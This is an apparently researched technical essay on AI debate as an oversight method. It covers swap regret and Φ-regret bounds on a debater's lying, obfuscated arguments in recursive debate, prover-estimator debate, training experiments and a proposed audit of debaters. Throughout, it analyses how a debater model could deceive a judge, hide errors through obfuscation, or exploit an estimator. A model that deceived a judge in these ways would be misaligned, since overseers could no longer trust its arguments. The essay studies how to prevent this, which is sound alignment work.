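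The assumption is more plausible for a debater that only selects evidence. Suppose it has to show the judge five of 40 quotations, and each adds a certain amount to its score. There are 658,008 possible selections but only 40 unknown values. The rewards would still fail to add up if two quotations were convincing only together, or if one repeated another. Even if they add up, the bound gives no useful guarantee until about 10¹⁹⁰ rounds. Older methods that treat every selection as a separate action would need about 6 × 10¹⁴ rounds for a swap regret of 0.1, ignoring constant factors.

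## Is it enough to rule out a chosen set of rewrites?

Guarding against a chosen set of rewrites takes far less computation than guarding against all of them, but it limits only the lies that those rewrites can correct. Other lies can remain because the developer did not think of the right rewrite, or because nobody can compute the honest argument that would beat them.

### A short list of rewriters

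A rewriter is a procedure, such as a second language model, that turns one text into another. One rewriter might replace each unsupported claim with a supported one, and another might tone down overconfident wording. The theory behind this approach concerns games and repeated decisions in general, so applying it to a debater's texts is only an illustration.

For a list Φ of K rewriters, let Rₜ be the debater's expected reward in round t, and let Rₜ(k) be what it would have earned if rewriter k had changed its text first. Then

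Φ-regret = maxₖ (1/T) Σₜ [ Rₜ(k) − Rₜ ]

The ε/γ bound on lying requires only one suitable rewriter. Suppose a rewriter replaces every lie of a certain kind with an honest text that earns at least γ more on average, and leaves all other texts alone. If Φ-regret is at most ε, lies of that kind make up at most ε/γ of play. With ten rewriters for ten kinds of lie, the bound applies to each kind separately, so lies could make up as much as 10ε/γ of play in total. Adding an eleventh rewriter that applies whichever of the ten fits the text lowers the bound on the total to ε/γ.

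A real rewriter will also spoil some honest texts. If these mistakes lower the debater's payoff by c per round on average, the bound becomes (ε + c)/γ. With ε = 0.01, γ = 0.1 and c = 0.01, lies could make up 20% of play instead of 10%.

Full swap regret treats lies and truths alike, but a developer can exclude from Φ every rewriter that would introduce a lie. The debater can then keep its Φ-regret low without lying, even if the judge prefers lies. But such a judge would not reward honest rewrites, so low Φ-regret would not stop the debater from lying either.

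### Learning weights over the rules

*No-Regret Learning in Convex Games* (Gordon, Greenwald and Marks, 2008) sets out the reduction from Φ-regret to external regret that Farina describes. Given a list of rewriters, an external-regret learner assigns each one a weight. The combined rule is to pick a rewriter at random with these weights and apply it. The debater plays a distribution over texts that this rule leaves unchanged, and the learner then receives Rₜ(k) as the reward for each rewriter k.

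As before, Φ-regret equals the learner's external regret, but the learner's only actions are now the K rewriters. With exponential weights, this regret is at most √(ln K / (2T)), which no longer depends on the number of possible texts.

The hard part is now finding a distribution that the combined rule leaves unchanged. Hazan and Kale, in *Computational Equivalence of Fixed Points and No Regret Algorithms, and Convergence*, consider learners that choose a point from a continuous region. They prove that an efficient algorithm for low Φ-regret exists if and only if there is an efficient way to find points that a given combined rule hardly moves. The method above shows the "if" direction.

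For the other direction, suppose an algorithm guarantees vanishing Φ-regret, and we want a point that a given rule φ in Φ hardly moves. Each time the algorithm proposes a point x, we give it rewards that are zero at x and increase in the direction of φ(x). Applying φ would have gained the distance from x to φ(x). If that distance were at least ε in every round, average regret would never fall below ε. So the algorithm must eventually propose a point that φ moves by less than ε.

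An exact solution would be a stationary distribution over 10⁹⁴⁰ possible texts. The sparse fixed point used by Chen and colleagues does not help. It relies on each rule involving only one or two particular texts, but a rewriter can change almost any text into many others.

### Stopping at a random rewrite

Zhang, Anagnostides and colleagues (2024) show in *Efficient Φ-Regret Minimization with Low-Degree Swap Deviations in Extensive-Form Games* that an approximate solution, which they call an expected fixed point, is enough and is easy to find. A text debater would start with a draft, apply the combined rule repeatedly, and submit one of the first L versions at random, counting the draft as the first.

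Let p₁ be the distribution of the draft, and let pₗ₊₁ be the distribution that results from applying the combined rule to pₗ. The debater plays

π = (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_L)/L

If the combined rule rewrites the submitted text once more, the distribution becomes

π′ = (p₂ + p₃ + … + p_{L+1})/L

Everything in between cancels when we subtract one from the other:

π′ − π = (p_{L+1} − p₁)/L

Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so p_{L+1} and p₁ can differ by at most 1 in average reward. One more rewrite therefore changes the debater's average reward by at most 1/L. The Φ-regret is at most the learner's external regret plus 1/L. (Zhang and colleagues get 2/L because their rewards run from −1 to 1.)

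For example, suppose the draft contains two unsupported claims, and the only rewriter corrects one at a time. With L = 100, the debater submits the draft in 1% of rounds, the version with one correction in another 1%, and the fully corrected text in the remaining 98%.

Stopping at random matters when rewriting never settles on a final version. If a rewriter expands short texts and shortens long ones, the versions alternate forever, and one more rewrite would completely change the last version. But if the debater picks one of 100 versions at random, its text is equally likely to be long or short, and another rewrite doesn't change those odds.

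Zhang and colleagues point out that TreeSwap uses the same idea, though it isn't described in terms of fixed points. It plays a uniform mixture of its d current strategies, which is an expected fixed point of the rule that replaces each level's strategy with the next level's. The terms for neighboring levels cancel, leaving an error of order 1/d, similar to the 1/d in TreeSwap's regret bound.

### The cost of a thousand rewriters

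Suppose a developer has 1,000 rewriters, one of which leaves every text unchanged. Exponential weights brings the learner's external regret down to 0.01 after

ln 1,000 / (2 · 0.01²) ≈ 34,500 rounds

With L = 100, the random stopping adds another 0.01, so Φ-regret is at most 0.02. To reach 0.01 in total, the developer could allow 0.005 for each part, which takes L = 200 and about 138,000 rounds. TreeSwap would need about 10¹⁰⁰³ rounds to reach a full swap regret of 0.01 for 200-token texts.

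Judging is most of the work. In each round, the debater submits one text, and the judge has to score all 1,000 versions of it so that the learner can update every weight. Over 34,500 rounds, that is 34.5 million evaluations. Producing the submitted text takes about 50 rewrites on average, and producing the other versions takes 999 more. If the opponent replies to each text before the judge decides, it has to reply to every version too.

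The table shows how the cost grows with the number of rewriters if the learner's external regret has to reach 0.01.

| Rewriters | Rounds | Judge evaluations per round | Judge evaluations in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11,500 | 10 | 115,000 |
| 1,000 | 34,500 | 1,000 | 34.5 million |
| 1,000,000 | 69,000 | 1,000,000 | 69 billion |

A long list costs few extra rounds but many extra evaluations.

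This calculation uses only one sampled text per round, which would have made full swap regret meaningless but causes little error with a short list of rewriters. Exponential weights has low regret on the scores it receives, whatever texts the debater draws, and the random stopping adds at most 1/L to that regret on average. The expected Φ-regret on the sampled texts is therefore also at most 0.02, provided the opponent fixes its strategy for the round before it sees the text. Random variation in the draws adds more than 0.017 in at most 1% of runs.

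A developer can reduce the number of rounds needed for important rewriters by giving them more weight at the start. *Comparator-Adaptive Φ-Regret* (Hait, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives a version of this result in which the total regret against a rule grows with √(T·log(1/p)), where p is the rule's starting weight. If the rewriter for unsupported claims starts with a weight of 10% instead of 0.1%, and the step size suits it, about 11,500 rounds are enough for that rewriter, but the others then need more.

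### Could an algorithm cover all rules at once?

Hait and colleagues cover all N^N swap functions without listing them by using starting weights. They give half of the total weight to functions that change few actions, and half to functions that send almost every action to the same action. The average regret against a swap function is then of order √(c·log N / T), where c is the number of actions the function changes or one more than the number of actions it does not send to its most common destination, whichever is smaller.

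A rule that corrects 100 particular texts has c = 100. For 200-token texts, reaching a regret of 0.1 against it would take about 22 million rounds, ignoring constants. But the algorithm must track all N actions, which is impossible for texts. A rule that corrects a false claim wherever it appears also has an enormous c, because it changes so many texts. In a list of 1,000 rewriters, though, it needs no more rounds than any other rule.

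In some problems, a compact description can replace a list of rules. Suppose an action is a point in a d-dimensional cube and the rules are all linear functions from the cube to itself. Gordon and colleagues describe each rule by a d × d table of numbers, whereas a list of the extreme rules would have (2d)^d entries. With d = 10, the table has 100 numbers and the list has about 10 trillion rules. It is unclear what compact description would work for rules that rewrite text.

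### The same restriction in prediction

Swap agnostic learning, which Gopalan, Kim and Reingold introduced in 2023, restricts the replacement rules for a predictor. For each number the predictor announces, a rule picks one model from a fixed class and uses that model's predictions instead. Contextual swap regret restricts the rules for a forecaster in the same way, but in swap agnostic learning the data come from a fixed source rather than an opponent.

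The restriction still allows many rules. With 101 possible forecasts and 1,000 models, there are 1,000¹⁰¹ rules, and the natural logarithm of that number is about 698. The formula for K rules then gives about 3.5 million rounds for a regret of 0.01, although listing the rules would be impossible.

Alternative forecasts are much easier to test than alternative arguments because one outcome scores every possible forecast. Once we know whether it rained, we can calculate the score that each whole percentage from 0 to 100 would have received. But the judge must make a new decision for each rewritten argument, so every rewrite rule a debater tests requires more decisions.

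### Lies beyond the rewriters' reach

A debater can have no regret against simple rules and still have large regret against a more complex one. Zhang and colleagues prove this with a game that we can read as three yes-or-no answers. Suppose the debater gives all three at random in each round. The first answer earns 1 if it is correct and 0 otherwise, and the other two earn nothing. The correct first answer is "yes" exactly when the debater says yes an odd number of times in that round.

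The debater earns 0.5 on average. A rule that uses all three answers could correct the first one every time and earn 1. But a rule that uses only two gains nothing, because "yes" and "no" are correct equally often whatever those two answers are. The same construction works with any number of answers, so for every level of complexity there is a game in which only a more complex rule can raise the average.

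Zhang and colleagues also give algorithms for rules of intermediate complexity. If a policy answers N yes-or-no prompts, such a rule can look up the policy's answers to k of them before changing its answer to another prompt. The algorithms reach average regret ε against all such rules in N^O(k)/ε² rounds. Setting k = 1 gives the linear rules, and k = N gives all swap functions. The exponent grows with k, so this approach is practical only for small k.

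Here the learner must also randomise over complete policies, instead of choosing the answer to each prompt independently. Zhang and colleagues prove that if it cannot, guaranteeing low regret is as hard as computing a Nash equilibrium, even for fairly simple nonlinear rules. A language model can randomise over policies only if it shares some randomness between prompts, rather than sampling each answer independently.

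A restricted list may also let an opponent who plans ahead exploit the learner. In the earlier example, the critic kept giving noncommittal replies when it should have searched for flaws. If the only rewriter on the list replaced those replies with endorsements, the critic would have had no Φ-regret, because endorsing flawed arguments earns nothing. The planner would still have profited just as much. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues observe that the kinds of regret that are easy to keep low often come with unclear guarantees about strategic play.

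### When the honest reply is too hard to find

Sometimes a winning honest reply exists, but no practical rewriter could produce it. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) addresses this difficulty, known as the obfuscated arguments problem, in recursive debate. In this kind of debate, one debater splits a claim into smaller claims and the other picks one to challenge, and they repeat this until the remaining claim is simple enough for a person to check. A dishonest debater can split an easy question into hard claims, so that both debaters know there is a mistake somewhere but neither can find it.

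For example, a dishonest debater might claim that a 600-digit number is prime when it is the product of two 300-digit primes. The debater divides all possible factors up to the number's square root into 1,000 ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor. A computer can quickly show that the number is not prime, so the opponent knows that one of the 1,000 claims is false. But no known method could find the factor in a reasonable time on an ordinary computer. If the opponent has to challenge one range, it will pick the right one only about once in 1,000 debates.

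The rule "challenge the range that contains the factor" would have found the false claim every time, but no one can run it. The opponent can therefore have almost no regret against any practical list of rewriters while losing nearly every debate in which it is right. This worry is more than theoretical, because Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that obfuscation arose naturally in earlier experiments.

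An earlier protocol avoided the problem by requiring debaters to write out the complete argument in a form people could check. For a large computer program, this would mean documenting in detail why every piece of code works. That gives up the main advantage of recursive debate, that the judge has to examine only a small part of the argument.

### Prover-estimator debate

The new protocol lets the opponent express doubt without finding the mistake. It has two players, a prover called Alice and an estimator called Bob:

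1. Alice answers the question and splits her argument into smaller claims.
2. Bob gives the probability that each claim is true.
3. Alice picks one claim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low.
4. They repeat the process for that claim until a person can judge what remains.

In the factoring example, Bob can give every range a 99.9% chance of containing no factor, which means he expects one of the 1,000 claims to be false. Alice now has to show that one of these probabilities is wrong. She doesn't know where the factor is either, so she cannot gain from her objections on average.

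The proof has to show that Bob can find suitable probabilities without much more computing power than Alice. It constructs them by online gradient descent, an external-regret method that repeatedly moves a set of numbers a small step in the direction that would have reduced the latest loss. The losses come from playing Alice against herself. If Alice could still tell which way Bob's probabilities were wrong, correcting them would reduce his loss, so once his regret is low, she can do little better than guess. Bob needs less computation when the method converges faster.

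Bob therefore only has to withstand the objections that Alice can compute, rather than be right about every claim. This resembles regret against a limited set of rules, except that Alice's abilities, rather than a developer's list, determine the set.

This works only if Bob can use Alice's strategies, for instance because both are copies of the same model. A much stronger Alice might see mistakes in his probabilities that he could not have anticipated. Bob's construction also takes Alice's strategy as given, so the guarantee applies to a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which Alice commits to a strategy and Bob responds. During training, Alice's strategy keeps changing, and Bob has to keep up.

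Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two guarantees for yes-or-no questions whose correct answer always has a proof that can be checked with the help of human judgments. An honest Bob can win on average against a dishonest Alice, even if her argument is obfuscated. An honest Alice can win against any dishonest Bob, but only if her argument is stable.

### What stability demands

An argument is stable if small changes in the probabilities of its parts cannot overturn its conclusion. The argument from 1,000 ranges is unstable. Suppose the number is prime and Alice honestly says so. Bob can still give the claim about each range a probability of 99.9%, which implies about one mistake in the whole argument. He is badly wrong about the conclusion but off by only 0.1 percentage points on each claim, so Alice has almost nothing to object to. Any long proof in which every step must be correct has the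 same weakness.

If the argument is unstable, the protocol may reject a true answer, but it does not reward a false one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore describe stability as a requirement for usefulness, not safety. But a debater who earns nothing for true answers on many questions has little reason to give them.

The size of the rewards also makes learning harder. To give Alice an incentive to be honest, the protocol multiplies the reward by a fixed factor at each level of the debate. The factor must be larger when smaller errors could matter. With a factor of 100 and three levels, a reward at the top level is one ten-thousandth of a reward at the bottom. If we rescale the rewards to lie between 0 and 1, the honesty margin could also be about one ten-thousandth for debates decided at the top. Limiting lies to 5% in such debates would require a regret of about 0.000005. This estimate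 combines the protocol's scoring with the ε/γ bound and is not a result from the paper.

One way to make an argument stable is to support each claim with many independent pieces of evidence and go by the majority. If 25 pieces are each wrong 10% of the time, independently, the majority is wrong about once in 6 million cases. But the protocol cannot check that the pieces are independent. If developers rely on majority voting for stability, safety also requires the pieces to be independent.

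The note *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction* examines what happens when the pieces of evidence aren't independent. Its author says no specialist has checked it, but the main example is simple. Suppose all 25 pieces rely on the same source, which is wrong 10% of the time. Each piece looks as reliable as before, but the majority is now wrong 10% of the time, and adding more evidence from the same source doesn't help.

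Even a weak correlation between errors limits the benefit of more evidence. If the errors of any two pieces have a correlation of 0.01, no amount of evidence reduces the variance of the average below that of 100 independent pieces. If each piece has a 10% chance of being wrong, the majority could still be wrong in about 0.6% of cases, however many pieces Alice supplies. Checking pieces one at a time would not reveal the correlation. The note suggests estimating it from a prover's past debates, but a dishonest prover could supply independent evidence until it had built up a good record.

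## What has been observed when models are trained?

A small network trained directly on swap regret can nearly match a classical algorithm in a game with three actions. But nobody seems to have measured the swap regret of a language model trained to debate. The closest debate experiment recorded only rewards and accuracy. Calibration studies give some indirect evidence, because they show that certain language models could gain little from simple changes to their confidence.

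### A network trained on swap regret

In *Training with (Swap) Regret Loss in a Single-Layer Self-Attention Model*, Park and Ozdaglar (2026) train a single self-attention layer to reduce squared swap regret. Self-attention is the part of a language model that combines information from different positions in a text. The layer takes as input the losses of all actions in past rounds and outputs action probabilities for the next round.

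The design copies Blum and Mansour's method. The layer has one unit, or head, for each action, and each head outputs a distribution over replacements for its action. A final step computes the stationary distribution. The network therefore only has to learn how each head should respond to past losses, because the rest of the method is built in.

Park and Ozdaglar prove that the training loss has a stationary point where each head runs exponential weights with a step size of order 1/√T, so the network exactly matches Blum and Mansour's method. The gradient is zero there, so training that starts at this point stays there. But the point need not be a minimum, and the proof does not show that training reaches it. The proof also assumes normally distributed random losses and full information about every action.

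They then trained networks from random starting weights and tested them on a version of rock-paper-scissors in which the equilibrium probabilities of the three moves are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. The table shows the most that either player could have gained per round by replacing one move with another, measured after 20 rounds in the game's payoff units.

| Player | Gain from the best single replacement |
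|---|---|
| Uniform play | 0.111 |
| Trained network | 0.063 |
| Blum and Mansour's method | 0.062 |

This gain is internal regret. Park and Ozdaglar also measured full swap regret, which was 0.096 for the trained network. Both results depend on multiplying the learned step size by three, the number of actions, because the heads receive smaller losses in play than they did in training. Without this correction, swap regret was 0.163.

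The design can't be extended to texts because it has N⁴ main weights for N actions, which is 81 for three actions and a trillion for a thousand.

Ordinary networks can also learn to reduce external regret. Park and Ozdaglar trained small two- and four-layer transformers, the type of network behind language models. After 20 rounds, the transformers' average external regret was about 0.22, compared with 0.35 for uniform play. Language models seem to need such training. In earlier tests cited by Park and Ozdaglar, the average regret of off-the-shelf models did not shrink over time when the losses were not random.

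### Learning to follow a mediator

*Learning Correlated Equilibrium Via Neural Network Regret Minimisation* (Sampat, 2026), a student dissertation at the University of Warwick, studies whether networks learn to use a mediator's advice. Two small networks play coordination games with two actions each. Each network receives the payoffs and a private recommendation. Sampat counts a game as a success if each network's most likely action matches its recommendation, whatever that recommendation is.

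Networks trained on ordinary regret ignored the mediator's recommendations, with a success rate of 0%. Making the recommendations more prominent in the input did not help, and neither did forcing the network to combine them with the payoffs. Early training on games where following the mediator gave a higher payoff than any Nash equilibrium raised the success rate to 43%.

Sampat then changed the objective to "obedience (swap) regret", the gain from disobeying a recommendation. The new networks succeeded in an average of 79% of unseen games, with a range of 68% to 90% across 100 evaluations of 100 games each.

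This doesn't show that low swap regret makes players follow advice. Two players who always choose the same equilibrium action have neither ordinary regret nor swap regret, so they can ignore the mediator under either objective. The new objective differs because it refers to the recommended action.

The published loss formula compares the recommended action with its alternatives and omits the player's own choice. Suppose both players earn 1 for matching and 0 otherwise, the mediator recommends the same action to both, and each follows the advice 80% of the time. Obeying earns 0.8 and disobeying earns 0.2, so the obedience loss is zero. But the player earns 0.8 · 0.8 + 0.2 · 0.2 = 0.68, and would gain 0.12 by always obeying.

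This may explain why the loss was already zero at the first check, after 9,000 of 900,000 training steps, while about a fifth of the test games still failed. The dissertation therefore measured obedience and outcomes, but not the swap regret of the players' actual choices. The comparison is also somewhat confounded, because the final networks had smaller layers and received the probabilities of the recommendations as an extra input.

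### Prover-estimator debate with language models

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained language models to play prover-estimator debate on questions from QuALITY. The prover and the estimator both started from a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, and further runs used 3-billion and 8-billion versions. Stronger models, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, judged the claims at the end of each debate.

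The estimator trained after every batch of debates to reduce its Brier score, the squared difference between its probability and the outcome. The prover trained after every fifth batch using GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning method, with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The main run had at most 100 batches, so the prover was updated only about 20 times.

Neither the estimator nor the prover clearly improved. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and its Brier score fluctuated. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the starting model stayed almost flat. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter run, the prover's smaller claims had little to do with the original claim, and the estimator gave each of them a probability near 50%. The largest model took four days to train on 120 batches, and its prover's reward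 still hovered near zero.

Guan and Hou report in their abstract that the models converged to degenerate strategies, either exploiting the estimator's weaknesses or settling into uninformative equilibria. The results give little support for exploitation, because the prover hardly changed and so can't have learned much about the estimator's weaknesses. Guan and Hou say a frozen prover would probably have behaved similarly. The results also don't establish an equilibrium, because that would require checking whether either player could gain by changing its strategy.

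The experiment measured outcomes but did not calculate any kind of regret. The estimator's swap regret would be easy to calculate, because it equals the calibration score when the reward is based on squared error. The Brier score alone is not enough to determine swap regret, since an estimator that always outputs 50% can score poorly and still have no swap regret.

### Incentives, optimiser or scale?

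Guan and Hou blame the failures on a mismatch between the protocol's incentives and the way gradient training works. They describe the failures as structural rather than a result of scale, but they list small models, little computing power and shallow debates among their limitations. They also did not measure obfuscation, the problem the protocol is meant to solve.

The optimiser and its feedback seem to be the most immediate problem. The prover barely responded to its rewards, so we can't infer from the experiment how a responsive prover would have behaved. The rewards were also noisy and only weakly related to correctness. Scale may matter too. Moving from 1 billion to 8 billion parameters did not help, but even the largest model was small by current standards and was trained only briefly.

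Measuring regret would help separate these explanations. If a simple rule, such as always challenging the claim with the highest probability, would have greatly increased the prover's reward, then training failed to make the prover follow its incentives. If no practical rule would have earned more and the prover still argued falsely, the incentives would be the more likely cause.

Guan and Hou propose starting with claims that a program can check, training the estimator separately, and freezing it before training the prover. If the frozen estimator made known errors and the prover still couldn't learn to exploit them, the failure would come from the optimiser or the model rather than from the two players adapting to each other.

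### What calibration shows

Some language models already resist simple changes to their outputs. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) study whether models are calibrated about the meaning of their answers. They ask a model the same question 50 times and group the answers by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer. They measure the model's confidence as the fraction of responses that give the most common answer, and compare it with how often that answer is right.

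They prove that perfect calibration of this kind is equivalent to local loss optimality, which means that no rule from a certain set could reduce the model's prediction loss. Each rule looks at the model's confidence and then raises or lowers the probability of every text that gives the most common answer. If a model is 70% confident but right only 60% of the time, the rule "whenever you are 70% confident, reduce it to 60%" lowers the average loss by

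0.6 · ln(0.6/0.7) + 0.4 · ln(0.4/0.3) ≈ 0.023

A calibrated model therefore has no Φ-regret for this set of rules, if we measure regret by prediction loss instead of a judge's reward. But the data come from a fixed source, so the result doesn't cover an opponent who adapts.

Nakkiran and colleagues expect base models, which have only learned to predict text, to be calibrated, because training should find any improvement that is easy to learn. The theorem doesn't prove this about real models, but they tested it in more than 650 evaluations on mathematical and factual questions, with models of 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. Nearly all base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, and the small ones did about as well as the large ones.

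Further training often made this calibration worse. In one comparison of three related 7-billion-parameter models, the base model and a version trained to imitate example answers were fairly well calibrated, but a version also trained on preferences between answers was much worse. Models trained to follow instructions were typically overconfident, as Nakkiran and colleagues expected from training that maximises reward.

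Reasoning step by step also disrupted calibration on mathematical questions. A model can adjust its confidence in advance only if it can predict which answer it will reach, and on hard problems it usually can't. To test this explanation, Nakkiran and colleagues trained small add-ons to predict a model's distribution of answers from the question alone. Models whose add-ons learned this easily were also better calibrated.

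### Why calibrated confidence is not honest argument

The calibration rules change how often a model gives an answer, but not what it says to support that answer. A model that answers correctly 60% of the time can be perfectly calibrated and still state its wrong answers as firmly as its right ones. A debater could likewise have well-calibrated 30% confidence in a claim and still argue for it as if it were certain.

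A base model is trained to predict text, but a debater is rewarded for persuading a judge, who may prefer confident falsehoods. Debate training also uses reinforcement learning, and the theory does not predict that this will preserve calibration.

Even for base models, the theory covers only questions that resemble the training data. Nakkiran and colleagues say they would expect different behaviour on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. A model that predicts human text well may repeat the false answers people often give.

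### How to test a debater directly

A direct test would change a debater's recorded arguments and check whether the changes would have earned a higher reward. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) proposes a similar audit for pricing algorithms. It tests whether a seller has low "calibrated regret", which is swap regret in the distributional setting. The auditor needs a log of each posted price, the resulting demand and the probabilities from which the algorithm drew the price.

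The log does not record what would have happened at other prices. The auditor can estimate this for prices the algorithm sometimes posts, and assumes the highest regret compatible with the data for the rest. That approach would not work for texts, because a debater produces almost none of the possible texts, and any of the others might have won.

But a debate auditor can run the judge again. The auditor also knows the rewards, while Hartline and colleagues have to estimate a seller's costs and find that some colluding sellers can pass by appearing to have higher costs. A test of a debater could have four steps:

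1. Record every prompt and argument, along with the versions of the opponent and the judge.
2. Choose a fixed list of rewriters before looking at any results. One could correct false claims, another could introduce them, and a third could make arguments longer.
3. Apply each rewriter to every argument, let the opponent reply to the new text, and have the judge score both the original and the changed debate.
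4. Average each rewriter's gain over all debates, including those it left unchanged.

The largest average gain from any rewriter on the list estimates Φ-regret for that list. If the rewriter that corrects false claims changes 20% of the arguments and gains 0.01 on average across all debates, its honest replacements earned an average of 0.05 more in the debates it changed. The gain from the rewriter that introduces falsehoods shows whether the judge would have rewarded more lying.

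The test needs a margin for random error. The original pricing audit, in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (2024), is designed to pass sellers whose regret is below a target and fail those whose regret is at least twice the target. Suppose we do the same for a debater with ten rewriters, using a target of 0.02 and a cutoff of 0.03. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 106,000 debates are enough to keep the chance of a wrong test result below 5% at either level. The judge then has to score just over a million rewritten debates. Fewer debates would be enough if most rewrites left the judge's verdict unchanged.

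Rewriters may also make unintended changes. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) examine this problem in *RATE*, which measures what reward models respond to. A language model asked to change only the sentiment of a text may also correct its typos, and those corrections may raise the reward. They therefore rewrite the text a second time to restore the original sentiment, then compare the two rewritten versions, both of which have corrected typos.

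For a debater, both comparisons are useful. Suppose its false arguments win 50% of debates, the honest rewrites win 58%, and rewriting those back into false arguments wins 55%. The gain that counts towards regret is 8 percentage points, since the debater could have used the honest rewrites. But only 3 of those points come from honesty, and the debater could gain the other 5 with better-written false arguments.

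The second comparison is reliable only if the unintended changes are the same in both directions and their effect on the reward does not depend on whether the text is honest. The first condition may fail if corrections make arguments longer and reversing the corrections makes arguments shorter.

A large gain would show that the debater's swap regret is high, provided the rewriter uses only the argument and not the prompt. A small gain would not rule out that another rewriter could have done better. The result would also apply only to the recorded debates. Hartline and colleagues describe a seller who flips a coin to choose between a colluding algorithm and a competitive one, and their audit tests only the algorithm that ran. A debater that passed would likewise need a new test after further training, or when it faced a different opponent or judge.
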